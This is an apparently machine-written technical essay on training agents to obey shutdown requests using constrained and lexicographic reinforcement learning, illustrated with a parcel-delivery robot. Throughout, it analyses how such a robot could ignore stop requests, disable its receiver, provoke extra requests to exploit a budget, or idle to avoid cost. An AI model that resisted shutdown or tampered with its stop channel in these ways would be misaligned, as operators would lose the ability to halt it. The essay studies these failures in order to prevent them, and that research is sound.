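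This happens because CMDPs violate independence as well as continuity. In the parcel example with a budget of 0.01, obeying every request has a cost of 0 and earns 9.2. Ignoring one request in five has a cost of 0.02, which is over budget, so obeying every request is better. Now suppose a coin toss at the start of each episode decides whether the robot obeys every request or follows the policy being compared. If that policy also obeys every request, the mixture still has a cost of 0 and earns 9.2. If it ignores one request in five, the mixture has a cost of 0.01 and earns 9.28, so it is within budget and better. The preference has reversed, although both policies were mixed with the same policy in the same proportion. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, construct a similar reversal and a second example that violates continuity.

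Choosing at random whether to obey is awkward in a machine that people have to rely on. Szepesvári notes that random choices can make a system harder to explain or hold to account, so engineers may prefer deterministic policies. But requiring deterministic policies makes CMDPs much harder to solve. Even checking whether any such policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. A strict ranking and a fixed penalty both avoid this problem because they always have a deterministic solution.

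### How large a penalty reproduces the ranking

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* acknowledges that a single reward may be enough for a specific task when the environment is known and fixed. One can calculate the penalty this reward must include for any environment with finitely many states and actions.

Let S₀ be the lowest expected stop cost that any policy can reach, and R₀ the highest task reward available at that cost. The ranking picks a policy with these two values. For the penalty to pick the same one, every policy π with a higher stop cost has to score lower:

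R(π) − λS(π) < R₀ − λS₀

Rearranged, this becomes:

λ > [R(π) − R₀] / [S(π) − S₀]

There are only finitely many deterministic policies, so the ratio on the right has a maximum, and any positive λ above it is large enough. Randomised policies don't change this, because their expected rewards and costs are weighted averages of those of deterministic policies. Policies with a stop cost of S₀ all receive the same penalty, so they are ordered by task reward, as in the strict ranking.

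In the parcel example, S₀ is 0 and R₀ is 9.2. The only deterministic alternative with a higher stop cost is to ignore every request, which gives a ratio of 0.8/0.1 = 8, as before. A designer who can't evaluate every policy can use a cruder bound, dividing the whole range of task reward by the smallest possible increase in stop cost. If the robot can also stay in the depot and earn nothing, this gives 10/0.1 = 100, which is much more than necessary but still works.

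*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a simpler way to rank individual episodes, which is to penalize a violation by more than the total lower-priority reward an episode can provide. In the parcel example, the penalty must exceed 10. With λ = 11, an episode with a violation scores at most −1, which is worse than any episode without one. This puts episodes in the right order, but not necessarily policies. A policy produces many different episodes by chance, so a policy with a small probability of a violation can still have a higher average score than a policy with none.

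Skalse and Abate proved that, except in special cases, no single reward function orders all policies the same way as a strict ranking, so a penalty cannot generally reproduce the ranking in full. One special case is when the two objectives are exact opposites, as in the parcel example when only x varies. This exception no longer applies once the robot can also stay in the depot. The ranking places staying in the depot, with no reward and no stop cost, above ignoring one request in a thousand. A penalty gives the same order only if λ is above 92,008. If the robot ignores one request in a million, λ must be above 92 million, and the required λ grows without limit as ignored requests become rarer.

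Skalse and Abate consider the full order of policies more important than the best policy, because training on a complex problem rarely finds the best policy, so the objective also has to compare imperfect ones correctly. That is a good reason to care about the order, but it doesn't show that a strict ranking gets the order right. A strict ranking places a robot that never leaves the depot above one that does its job but ignores one shutdown request in a million, and most operators would prefer the second robot.

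The other weakness of a large penalty is that the calculation holds for only one environment. If the robot is later given a parcel worth 50 and still gets partial credit of 2 for stopping, it gains 48 points by ignoring a request. A penalty of 9 or 11 is then far too small, while a strict ranking needs no adjustment.

### The idleness objection

If the stop cost counts requests lost in transmission, a robot that never leaves the depot comes first under a strict ranking, as the previous section showed. Misread requests have the same effect. Suppose a robot misreads 2% of requests, perhaps mistaking a shouted instruction for street noise, and obeys the rest. Its expected stop cost is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, and it earns 9.216. A robot that stays in the depot with its motors off earns nothing, but it ranks higher because its stop cost is 0. It would still rank higher if the working robot misread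 only one request in a billion.

Benavoli and colleagues discuss the same difficulty for a rule against killing. Driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident, so a robot that puts this rule above everything else might refuse to fetch a coffee by car. They reply that shutdown is easier to handle because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, for instance by having a qualified pilot ready to take over from an autopilot. This answers the worry that stopping may be dangerous, but the robot could still misread the command. Their model has no errors at the level of the shutdown command, so compliance is always 0 or 1 and ties are common. In practice, small differences in the chance of an error will break almost every tie, so the task would hardly ever affect the robot's choice.

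Changing how the stop cost is defined may not prevent idleness. D2 counts shutting down without being asked as a violation, but the robot could still stay switched on in the depot and do nothing. The designer might then require it to switch itself off completely after a request, so that standing still no longer counts as having stopped. If an idle robot and a working robot both misread 2% of requests, they would then have the same stop cost, and the task reward would break the tie in favour of working. But if the depot is quieter than the street and the idle robot misreads only 1.9%, idling would rank higher again. Counting only the requests that the robot recognises would reduce the stop cost of working to zero, but it would also reward the robot for recognising fewer requests, much like rewarding it for disabling its receiver.

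A penalty can handle the misreading. The working robot scores 9.216 − 0.002λ, which is more than the idle robot's zero as long as λ is below 4,608. Any λ between 8 and 4,608 therefore produces a robot that works and obeys every request it recognises. Above 4,608, the robot stays in the depot, as it does under the strict ranking.

The usual remedy within a ranking is a tolerance τ. Skalse and colleagues define a version that keeps every policy whose score on the higher-priority objective is within τ of the best available, then chooses among them by the next objective. Measuring from the best policy matters because pairwise comparisons can form a cycle. Suppose three policies have stop costs of 0, 0.0015 and 0.003, and task rewards of 1, 2 and 3. With a tolerance of 0.002, the second policy ties with the first on stop cost and beats it on reward, and the third beats the second in the same way.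 But the first beats the third on stop cost, because the gap of 0.003 exceeds the tolerance.

A tolerance of τ is the same as a budget of S₀ + τ. Its advantage over an ordinary budget is that the designer doesn't need to know S₀, the lowest stop cost that any policy can reach. When the robot can stay in the depot, however, S₀ is zero, and the tolerance is simply a budget under another name. The designer then has to know how often the robot misreads requests:

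| Tolerance or budget | Best policy | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never leaves the depot | 0 |
| 0.001 | Works in half of all episodes and obeys every request it recognises | 4.608 |
| 0.002 | Always works and obeys every request it recognises | 9.216 |
| 0.01 | Always works and ignores about 8% of the requests it recognises | 9.28 |

The robot is idle for part of the time if the tolerance is too small, and disobeys on purpose if it is too large, because the objective doesn't distinguish a request the robot misread from one it understood and ignored. Choosing a tolerance also means accepting some rate of violations in exchange for useful work, which a strict ranking was supposed to rule out. Within the tolerance, the stop cost has no weight, so the robot will use all of the tolerance for even a tiny gain in task reward.

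Setting a penalty therefore requires knowing how much the agent could gain by disobeying, while setting a tolerance requires knowing how often it will fail to obey by accident. The possible gain is probably easier to bound for an agent with a narrow job, such as a parcel robot. The case for a strict ranking is strongest for agents that take on open-ended work, because their possible gain may be impossible to bound.

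The designer can also combine a penalty with a constraint by maximising R − 9S with a budget of 0.01. In the parcel example, the penalty removes the reason to use the rest of the budget, so the robot obeys every request it recognises and its stop cost stays at 0.002. If training also includes parcels worth 50, the penalty is too small to prevent deliberate disobedience on those deliveries, but the budget still limits the average stop cost to 0.01.

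## Training with a constraint and a Lagrange multiplier

With a constraint, the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty, but the training algorithm still uses one. It starts with a penalty λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, on each unit of stop cost. It raises λ while the agent is over budget and lowers it while the agent is under budget. The method is popular because any algorithm that can maximise a single reward can train the agent on the task reward minus this penalty. Its serious weakness for stop requests is that a run can meet the budget on average and still end with a policy that ignores every request.

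### One round of training

The algorithm combines the task reward R(π), the stop cost S(π) and the budget d in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ[S(π) − d]

It looks for the policy that makes L as large as possible and for the multiplier, zero or above, that makes L as small as possible. With λ fixed, the term λd is a constant, so the best policy is the one that a fixed penalty of λ would select. Each round of training has four steps:

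1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes, and record task reward and stop cost separately.
2. Update the critics, which are networks that predict how much reward or cost is still to come from a given state.
3. Adjust the policy slightly so that R − λS increases.
4. Update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η(measured stop cost − d)), where η is a step size.

In the parcel example with a budget of 0.01 and η = 1, a batch in which the robot ignores every request has a stop cost of 0.1, which raises λ by 0.09. A batch in which it obeys every request has a stop cost of zero, which lowers λ by 0.01.

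These figures are averages, and small batches can differ from them. Suppose a batch has 100 episodes and the policy exactly meets its budget of one violation per 100 episodes on average. About 37% of batches will then contain no violations and 26% two or more, so λ keeps changing even when the policy needs no correction.

Algorithms differ in whether they train one critic or two. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, train a single critic on the reward minus λ times the cost. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, train one critic for reward and another for cost, because λ may change quickly. Suppose λ rises from 7 to 9. A combined critic trained with λ = 7 values ignoring a request at 10 − 7 = 3, which is more than the 2 for obeying, and needs further training to reach the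 correct value of 1. Separate critics predict a reward of 10 and a cost of 1 for any λ, so the algorithm only has to recombine their predictions using the new λ.

A large λ also makes the policy updates larger, which can destabilise learning. Stooke and colleagues therefore divide the whole objective by 1 + λ. At λ = 8, this gives the task reward a weight of 1/9 and the stop cost a weight of 8/9.

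The λ that training has to reach depends on the scale of the reward. If every task reward in the parcel example were ten times larger, the threshold would rise from 8 to 80, and λ would need ten times as many updates to reach it. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by scaling the cost part of each update to match the size of the reward part. They tested the correction in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move around hazards. In one task, training with the correction went almost identically whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

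### How fast the multiplier should move

Tessler and colleagues have the critic learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest, with the multiplier's step size shrinking towards zero relative to the policy's. This gives the policy time to become nearly optimal for the current multiplier before the multiplier changes. They prove that training under these conditions converges to a policy that satisfies the constraint, assuming that every local minimum of the constrained quantity also satisfies it.

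When the multiplier rises slowly, the agent commits many violations early in training. If λ starts at 0 and η is 1, the parcel robot ignores every request for 89 updates before λ passes 8. With 100 episodes per batch, it ignores 890 requests in that time, or about 89,000 if η is 0.01.

When Stooke and colleagues increased the step size for λ in Safety Gym, the swings in cost became smaller and shorter and eventually disappeared, but the robots collected less reward. At the largest settings, λ jumped between extremes, so the policy spent much of its time learning only to avoid costs.

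The designer can also start λ above the threshold. If λ starts at 10, the parcel robot obeys from the first update. This keeps it under budget, so λ falls by 0.01 with each update. After 200 updates λ reaches 8, and the robot starts to ignore requests. A high starting value only postpones the violations, unless the budget is zero.

Sending more requests in training than will occur in use saves training time but doesn't reduce the number of violations. Suppose requests come in half of all episodes, and the designer raises the budget to 0.05 so that it still allows one ignored request in ten. The threshold stays at 8, and λ, starting from 0, now passes it after 18 updates instead of 89. By then, the robot has ignored about 900 requests, roughly as many as before.

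### Why the right multiplier can give the wrong policy

For each λ, write D(λ) for the largest value of L that any policy reaches. In the parcel example, the best policy ignores every request below λ = 8 and none above it, so:

D(λ) = 10 − 0.09λ, for λ up to 8

D(λ) = 9.2 + 0.01λ, for λ from 8 upwards

D(λ) is never lower than the best task reward within the budget, because L is at least as large as R for every policy within the budget. The minimum of D(λ) is 9.28, at λ = 8, which equals the task reward of the best policy within the budget. This equality is called strong duality, or a "zero duality gap".

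Altman's 1999 book is the standard reference on constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs). *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves strong duality for CMDPs with continuous states and actions. The theorem requires bounded rewards and at least one policy that is strictly under budget (Slater's condition). The parcel example satisfies Slater's condition with a budget of 0.01, because obeying every request has a cost of zero.

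Strong duality needs a proof here because expected reward is not a concave function of the policy, and such problems can have a duality gap. The proof describes each policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies. For any two policies, some single policy produces any given mixture of their frequencies. For instance, a robot that ignores each request with probability 0.1 reproduces a 10:90 mixture of one that ignores every request and one that obeys every request. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the budget, which together with Slater's condition gives strong duality.

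Using a neural network for the policy changes little if the network is flexible enough. Paternain and colleagues show that if the network's action probabilities are off by at most ε in every state, its visit frequencies are off by at most ε/(1 − γ). Uncertainty about the environment is a bigger problem. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability may lie anywhere in a range, and the duality gap is positive unless that range is a single value.

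Strong duality only guarantees that the best value of L equals the best reward within the budget. At λ = 8, L equals 9.28 for every x, from a robot that always obeys to one that never does. Training can therefore find the right multiplier without determining how many requests the robot should ignore.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), by the four researchers who proved the 2019 theorem, explains this with an example. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a point between them. Choosing at random between the two available moves solves the problem. But for almost any pair of multipliers, the best policy breaks at least one requirement, for instance by staying in one region forever. When both multipliers equal 1, all policies tie. The researchers add that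 such cases are probably common. With λ fixed, some deterministic policy is always optimal, but the solution of a CMDP is often random, and a random policy can be optimal for that λ only if several policies tie.

In the parcel example, the tie produces a cycle. Suppose λ starts at 7.995 and the policy adapts fully to each new value of λ. The robot ignores every request for one update, which raises λ to 8.085. It then obeys every request for nine updates while λ falls back to 7.995, and the cycle repeats. Over the ten updates, the average stop cost is 0.01 and the average reward is 9.28, as the theory predicts. But each policy in the run obeys either every request or none, rather than ignoring one in ten, so the saved policy depends on the update at which training ends.

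Shrinking η keeps λ closer to 8 but doesn't remove the cycle, because the best policy still jumps each time λ crosses the threshold. Convergence proofs for methods with a slowly updated multiplier normally require the best policy to change gradually with λ, which it doesn't do here.

Real policies adapt with a delay, which lengthens the cycle. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues trained a policy and its multipliers together for 400,000 short runs of the monitoring problem. One multiplier crossed its threshold after about 382,000 runs, but the policy switched only after about 390,000. If the parcel robot took 20 updates to respond, it would ignore every request for about 22 updates in a row, then obey for 200.

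One remedy is to save every policy from the run and deploy their average by drawing one at random for each episode. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that this takes a lot of memory and that the guarantee holds only on average over the draw, so any single policy may be far over budget. If an operator with 200 parcel robots permanently assigned each one a randomly drawn policy, about 20 robots would never stop.

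Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead give the policy λ as an extra input and keep updating λ after deployment. If some policy is strictly within every limit, their method meets the limits in the long run with probability one, and its reward falls short of the best possible by an amount proportional to η. This works well for a task like monitoring two regions but not for stop requests, because after obeying for many deliveries, the robot would ignore every request for a while and still meet the limit in the long run.

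### When the budget is zero or too small

With a budget of zero, the measured cost can't be below budget, so λ never falls. This helps if the robot reads every request correctly. Once λ climbs past 8, the robot starts to obey every request and λ stops rising, so the last policy of the run is the right one. However, the theorem of Paternain and colleagues no longer applies, because no policy is strictly under budget.

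A robot that misreads 2% of requests has a stop cost of 0.002 even when it obeys every request it recognises, so with η = 1, λ keeps rising by 0.002 per update. About 2.3 million updates after passing 8, λ reaches 4,608, where staying in the depot scores higher than working. The robot then stays there permanently, because its stop cost is zero and λ no longer changes. For almost the whole run, the robot worked and obeyed every request it recognised, as the operator wanted, so a designer who stopped training early enough would not discover the problem.

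A small positive budget doesn't solve it. With a budget of 0.001, working puts the robot 0.001 over and idling puts it 0.001 under, so λ settles around 4,608. Half of the policies in the run then work, at twice the permitted stop cost, and the other half idle and never make a delivery.

Tessler and colleagues allow an upper limit on λ. A limit of 100 would prevent the idling, since it lies between the thresholds of 8 and 4,608. But with a zero budget, λ would eventually reach the limit and stay there, which amounts to a fixed penalty of 100. The designer would have to know roughly where both thresholds lie, which the constraint was supposed to make unnecessary. Skalse and colleagues use multipliers inside a strict ranking and add a small tolerance so that some policy always satisfies Slater's condition.

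### Four algorithms and their results

The best-known constrained algorithms date from 2017 to 2020 and still serve as baselines. The oldest of the four, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), does without a slowly learned multiplier. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, solve a small constrained problem at every update. Among policies close to the current one, they pick the policy with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost is within the budget. The estimates come from data gathered with the current policy, so the new policy may exceed the budget, but only up to a limit:

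S(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ is the permitted distance between the old and new policies, and ε is the largest change in expected future cost, in any one state, from choosing the action with the new policy. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the last term is about 1,400ε. The parcel robot's stop cost is at most 1 per episode, so the bound is uninformative unless ε is below about 0.0007. Guaranteeing that the robot stays within twice its budget of 0.01 would require ε to be below 0.000007. CPO may do much better in practice, but the bound gives little assurance that the robot will comply with stop requests.

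Tessler and colleagues developed reward-constrained policy optimisation, which includes a penalty for violations in the reward that the critic learns to predict. They tested it on six simulated robots, with average motor torque limited to 25% of the maximum, and compared it with fixed penalties. On the HalfCheetah robot, a fixed penalty of 0.00001 gave 40.8% torque and a reward of 2,462, while a penalty of 0.1 gave 13.9% torque and a reward of about zero. The adaptive method gave 26.7% torque and a reward of 1,547, a compromise that none of the fixed penalties produced.

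That result was still over the limit, as were two of the other five. The excess was at most 1.7 percentage points, which does little harm to a motor. A similar excess in stop cost would matter more, since 1.7 points on a budget of 0.01 would let the parcel robot ignore more than a quarter of requests instead of a tenth. On the Walker2d robot, training with no penalty gave 24.6% torque and a reward of 3,364, while the adaptive method went slightly over the limit and got a reward of only 592.

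PPO-Lagrangian, the simplest of the four, adds the multiplier update to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Stooke and colleagues report that simple Lagrangian methods of this kind did at least as well as CPO in the 2019 study that introduced Safety Gym.

Stooke and colleagues then changed the multiplier update itself. They noticed that the usual update is a form of integral control, which engineers use in devices such as thermostats. It reacts to the accumulated excess over the budget, so λ stays high for some time after the cost has fallen and stays low for some time after it has risen. They added a proportional term and a derivative term, which together give PID control:

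λ = max(0, K_P × current excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × latest rise in cost)

The proportional term responds immediately to a violation and weakens when the cost falls, which damps the swings. The derivative term responds when the cost is rising, even before the cost reaches the limit. With the usual update, Stooke and colleagues saw swings or overshoot in most Safety Gym tasks. Adding the proportional term removed most of the swings and reduced the total excess cost during training across a wide range of step sizes, while the robots still collected high rewards. If the parcel robot's policy changed gradually, the same damping could let it settle at x = 0.1 instead of alternating between 0 and 1.

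A later comparison was less favourable. *Saute RL* (2022) measured the safety cost per episode during training in a task called Car Goal:

| Method | Mean | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
| Usual multiplier update | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| PID-controlled multiplier | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |

All three constrained methods had a lower mean cost than unconstrained training, but their worst episodes were about as bad or worse. *Saute RL* also reports no significant difference between PID control and the usual update, even after considerable tuning. The paper presents a rival method, which may have affected how well its baselines did. The two studies also measured different things. PID control steadies the average cost from one update to the next, but the average can be steady even if one episode in a hundred goes very badly.

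None of these experiments includes a stop request. The robots in Safety Gym incur a cost whenever they touch a hazard, and hazards often lie in their path, so the training data contains many violations. The parcel robot receives only one request in ten episodes, and its batches contain fewer violations as it becomes more obedient. The benchmark results may therefore overstate how well the same algorithms would enforce stop compliance.

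### Violations during learning

A constraint on the final policy does not limit how many violations occur during training. This hardly matters in a simulator, but a robot learning on real streets would be ignoring real shutdown requests. *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) treats the total cost over all the policies in a run as a separate objective, and also tries to avoid policies that are safe on average but occasionally produce an episode with a very high cost.

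Their method changes how existing algorithms update the policy. Before each update, it finds a nearby policy that scores worse on the current estimates, then updates the actual policy in the direction that would improve the worse one. In a simplified case, they show that this gives more weight to rare actions that turned out badly and less to rare actions that turned out well. This weighting should suit stop requests, because ignoring one is a rare bad action for a policy that almost always obeys.

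Mani and colleagues added the method to four algorithms, including CPO and PID-controlled multipliers, and tested the results on two Safety Gym tasks and two walking robots, where each fall counted as a violation. Safety, task performance or both improved on every task. With PID control, the improvement held for every starting value of λ they tried. The method also reduced the cost of the worst episodes. But on the harder walking task, the 95th percentile of the cost per episode stayed close to 1, so the robot still fell in roughly one episode in twenty or more. A robot that ignored stop requests that often would not be ready for use, so results like these support training in simulation first.

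### Making the last policy meet the budget

Much of the recent theory concerns guarantees that the final policy of a run, called the "last iterate", is close to the best policy within the budget. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the goal as a last-iterate guarantee that covers several constraints at once and doesn't weaken as the numbers of states and actions grow. Several earlier methods handle only one constraint, which is a drawback for stop compliance if the designer wants separate budgets for disobeying stop requests and for interfering with them.

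Lu and colleagues add a small bonus for randomness, or entropy, to the policy's objective. For each λ, this leaves exactly one best policy, which changes smoothly as λ changes. If the bonus has weight h and affects only the choice between obeying and ignoring, the best share of requests for the parcel robot to ignore is:

x = 1 / (1 + e^((λ − 8)/h))

With h = 1, x is 0.5 at λ = 8 and 0.1 at λ = 10.2. When the robot ignores more than a tenth of requests, λ rises and x falls. When it ignores less than a tenth, λ falls and x rises. With a small enough step size, training therefore settles at x = 0.1, and the last policy can be used as it is. In a demonstration with only two actions, Lu and colleagues show that an older method oscillates while theirs settles on the best policy that satisfies the constraint.

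Their faster variants also shrink λ at every update by a small fraction ημ, where μ is a small constant. This speeds up convergence, but λ now stops changing when the excess cost equals μλ, so the final policy is always slightly over budget. In the parcel example with μ = 0.0001, the stop cost settles at about 0.011 instead of 0.010. A designer can compensate by training with a slightly smaller budget than the real one.

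Lu and colleagues' main advance is to drop an assumption behind most earlier guarantees, that an episode can start in any state, including every point at which a stop request might arrive. Their basic method updates the policy once for each change in λ. The number of policy updates required to bring the final policy within ε of both the best reward and the budget grows as 1/ε^5, ignoring slower-growing factors. If training first solves the problem almost exactly at the starting value of λ, the number grows only as 1/ε^3.5. An earlier method without the assumption had a rate of 1/ε^10 and worked only for episodes of limited length. Even at the best of these rates, reducing ε to a tenth of its size takes about 3,000 times as many updates. The proofs cover problems with a finite table of states and a simple class of policies for larger problems, but not the deep networks that most designers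 would use.

Entropy makes a zero budget harder to meet. The formula gives x = 0 only when λ is infinite, so even a robot that reads every request perfectly keeps ignoring a few as λ rises. With a budget of 0.01, training converges to a robot that ignores one request in ten at random, which is what the designer asked for.

### Language models

Safe RLHF, which Dai, Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a Lagrange multiplier to fine-tune language models. People compare pairs of answers, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. One model learns to predict a reward from the helpfulness judgements, and another learns to predict a cost from the harmlessness judgements. Fine-tuning then maximises the average reward while the multiplier keeps the average cost within a limit.

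A designer could count ignored stop requests as part of that cost. But the limit applies to the average over all prompts, so a model could ignore every request if requests were rare enough, as with the parcel robot. For a stricter limit that applies per request, the designer could add 1 for each ignored request, subtract 0.1 for every request, ignored or not, and require the average to be zero or less. The model could then ignore at most one request in ten, however rare requests are, and the training method would stay the same.

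However, the subtraction creates a new loophole. Every extra request that the model provokes and obeys lets it ignore more of the genuine ones without exceeding the budget, so a budget per request is safe only with a separate constraint on provoking requests.

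## Training with a strict ranking of rewards

No finite penalty on stop cost reproduces a strict ranking in every environment, so a designer can't encode the ranking as a single reward for an ordinary learning algorithm. The algorithm has to keep stop cost and task reward separate during training and compare them in order of priority. Some methods estimate a separate value for each objective and use these values to filter the agent's actions. Others adjust the policy directly, and the best-known of these uses Lagrange multipliers again.

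### Filtering actions one objective at a time

Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári proposed the filtering method in 1998 as an extension of Q-learning, and Skalse and colleagues generalised it and proved that it converges. The agent keeps two tables. Q₁(s, a) estimates the stop value of taking action a in state s, which is minus the stop cost still to come. Q₂(s, a) estimates the task reward still to come. To choose an action, the agent:

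1. finds the highest stop value available in the current state
2. discards every action whose stop value is more than the tolerance τ below it
3. picks the action with the highest task value among those that remain.

With a small probability that shrinks over time, it picks at random instead, so that it keeps exploring.

In the parcel example, once a request has arrived, obeying it has a stop value of 0 and ignoring it has a stop value of −1. For any τ below 1, the filter rules out ignoring it, so the robot obeys even though finishing earns 10 points and stopping earns 2. This holds however rare requests are, because the robot compares the actions after the request has arrived. The filter therefore does better than a budget per episode, which lets the robot ignore every request if requests are rare enough.

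After each step, the agent updates both tables:

Q₁(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q₁(s, a) + α [−c + γ max Q₁(s′, a′)], taken over all actions a′

Q₂(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q₂(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q₂(s′, a′)], taken over the actions a′ that pass the filter in s′

Here α is the learning rate, and c and r are the step's stop cost and task reward. Each objective can have its own discount factor γ.

The restriction in the second update keeps reward that the agent will never collect out of its value estimates. Suppose the robot can choose at the start between delivering its parcel and sorting parcels in the depot, where no requests arrive and the reward is 9.5. An obedient robot earns 9.2 from delivering, so it should sort. If the update for Q₂ took the maximum over all actions, it would give delivering a value of 10, which is what a robot earns if it ignores requests on the road. The robot would then choose to deliver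 and earn 9.2 instead of 9.5.

The restriction also removes a protection against tampering. Orseau and Armstrong showed that ordinary Q-learning disregards forced stops, so it assigns setting off a value of 10, which is higher than the 9.9 for disabling the receiver. Lexicographic Q-learning accounts for the robot's own obedience and assigns setting off a value of only 9.2. If the stop cost counts only the requests that reach the robot, both actions have a stop value of 0, and the choice depends on the task value, which is higher for disabling the receiver. Q₁ must therefore include the cost for interference.

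### How small the tolerance has to be

Skalse and colleagues prove that the method converges to a policy that is optimal under the ranking if five conditions hold. The states and actions are finite in number, and the rewards are bounded. Either every discount factor is below 1, or every policy eventually ends the episode. The learning rates shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite, which requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. The last condition concerns the tolerance:

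0 < τ < min |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a′)|

The minimum is over all objectives i, states s and pairs of different actions, and q_i denotes the true values that the tables estimate.

Taken literally, this condition rules out ties. If two actions have exactly the same stop value in some state, the minimum is zero and no τ satisfies the condition. But without ties, the stop value alone determines the action in every state, so the theorem would cover only problems where the task reward has no effect.

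The paper's supplement repeats the condition, but the proof there shows its purpose. From some point in training onwards, the filter must keep exactly the actions that truly tie for best. The supplement also notes that two actions with equal true values can have different estimates, so a tolerance that shrinks too fast could discard one of them by mistake. Ties are therefore clearly meant to occur, and the condition makes sense if the minimum covers only nonzero differences. The tolerance then has to be larger than the errors in the estimates and smaller than the smallest real difference.

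Skalse and colleagues describe the 1998 algorithm as the case τ = 0, which leaves no room for estimation error. If two routes have the same true stop value but their estimates are −0.0010 and −0.0011, the agent takes the first route even if the second is twice as fast.

A designer seldom knows the smallest real difference in advance. Skalse and colleagues suggest letting τ shrink more slowly than the estimates converge, which they expect to work but don't prove. When the scale of the reward is unknown, they also suggest setting τ to a fixed proportion of the best value. A fixed proportion works badly for a stop cost, because in states where the robot can be perfectly safe, the best stop value is 0 and the tolerance is also 0.

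### What a tolerance lets through

Suppose the designer counts a request from the moment the operator sends it, so that a robot with its receiver off incurs a stop cost. Requests come in 10% of episodes, 100 steps after the start, and the stop cost has a discount factor of 0.99. Disabling the receiver at the start then has a stop value of:

−0.1 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ −0.037

Leaving the receiver on has a stop value of 0. With τ = 0.05, the two actions count as tied, and the robot disables its receiver because that earns 9.9 instead of 9.2. The chance of a violation is still 10%, but discounting reduces the expected stop cost by nearly two thirds. A tolerance of 0.03 would distinguish the two actions here, but not if the request came after 200 steps, because the gap would then be only 0.013. It is better to leave the stop cost undiscounted, which the theorem allows if every policy eventually ends the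 episode. The gap is then 0.1 however late the request comes.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any tolerance τ, the policy's expected stop cost in the long run exceeds the lowest possible by at most τ/(1 − γ). With τ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 5, which is uninformative for an episode with one request because its stop cost can't exceed 1.

The bound is so large because the filter allows a loss of up to τ at every decision, and these losses can add up. Skalse and colleagues show that the bound can't be improved in general, using an agent that chooses forever between a reward of τ and a reward of zero. The filter allows the agent to choose zero every time. A delivery robot could have a milder version of this problem. If it passes 20 junctions and the faster option at each carries a 4% chance of a violation, a tolerance of 0.05 allows the faster option every time. A robot that always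 takes it has a 56% chance of at least one violation.

To guarantee an excess stop cost of at most 0.001 with γ = 0.99, τ would have to be 0.00001. A neural network that has seen few violations is unlikely to estimate stop values to five decimal places, so its errors would break most ties at that tolerance. This is a more serious obstacle than the wording of the theorem. A tolerance small enough to make the bound useful is probably too small to absorb the network's errors.

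The same bound holds for the second objective in the ranking, but there is no comparable bound for the third or any lower objective. A loose tolerance on the first objective can allow an action that looks good on the second and is arbitrarily bad on the third. If the designer ranks avoiding disobedience first, avoiding interference second and the task third, only the task lacks a guarantee, and most operators would rather lack it there than on either of the other two.

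### Thresholds and slack

A designer can also define a tie by a fixed target (a threshold) instead of a distance from the best action (a slack). *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, by Tercan and Prabhu, gives the example of a journey, where a threshold requires arriving within 30 minutes and a slack allows a trip up to 20% slower than the fastest possible one. According to Tercan and Prabhu, the 1998 algorithm used thresholds, capping every value at its target so that all sufficiently good actions tied.

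Wray and colleagues introduced slack in 2015 for problems where the designer knows all the transition probabilities. They proved that their method finds the desired policy if the slacks are small enough. According to Tercan and Prabhu, slacks this small are generally too tight to express what a user wants, though later work found that the method can still be useful with larger ones. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) still uses the same procedure for planning. It solves for the top cost, keeps the actions within a small slack of the best, and moves on to the next cost. The top cost can be the highest cost of any single step instead of the total, in which case the state stores the highest cost so far. With a stop cost of 0 or 1 at each step, this measures the probability of at least one violation, but once a robot has ignored one request,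 ignoring another does not increase this cost.

Tercan and Prabhu show that thresholds can fail even in a small maze. The agent's top objective is to reach a goal, which gives the only reward, and its second is to avoid bad tiles. The direct route takes two moves and crosses a bad tile, while the route around it takes four. With discounting, only the final move into the goal meets the threshold. Everywhere else the agent is below the threshold, so it pursues the goal alone and ignores the bad tiles. Without discounting, every action from which the agent could still reach the goal meets the threshold, so the agent can keep meeting it without ever reaching the goal.

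Allowing slack does not help either. With a goal reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the direct move has a value of 0.99, standing still for a step 0.980, and the first move of the detour 0.970. Any slack that permits the detour therefore also permits standing still, which avoids bad tiles just as well. The same is true at the next step, so the agent could stand still indefinitely.

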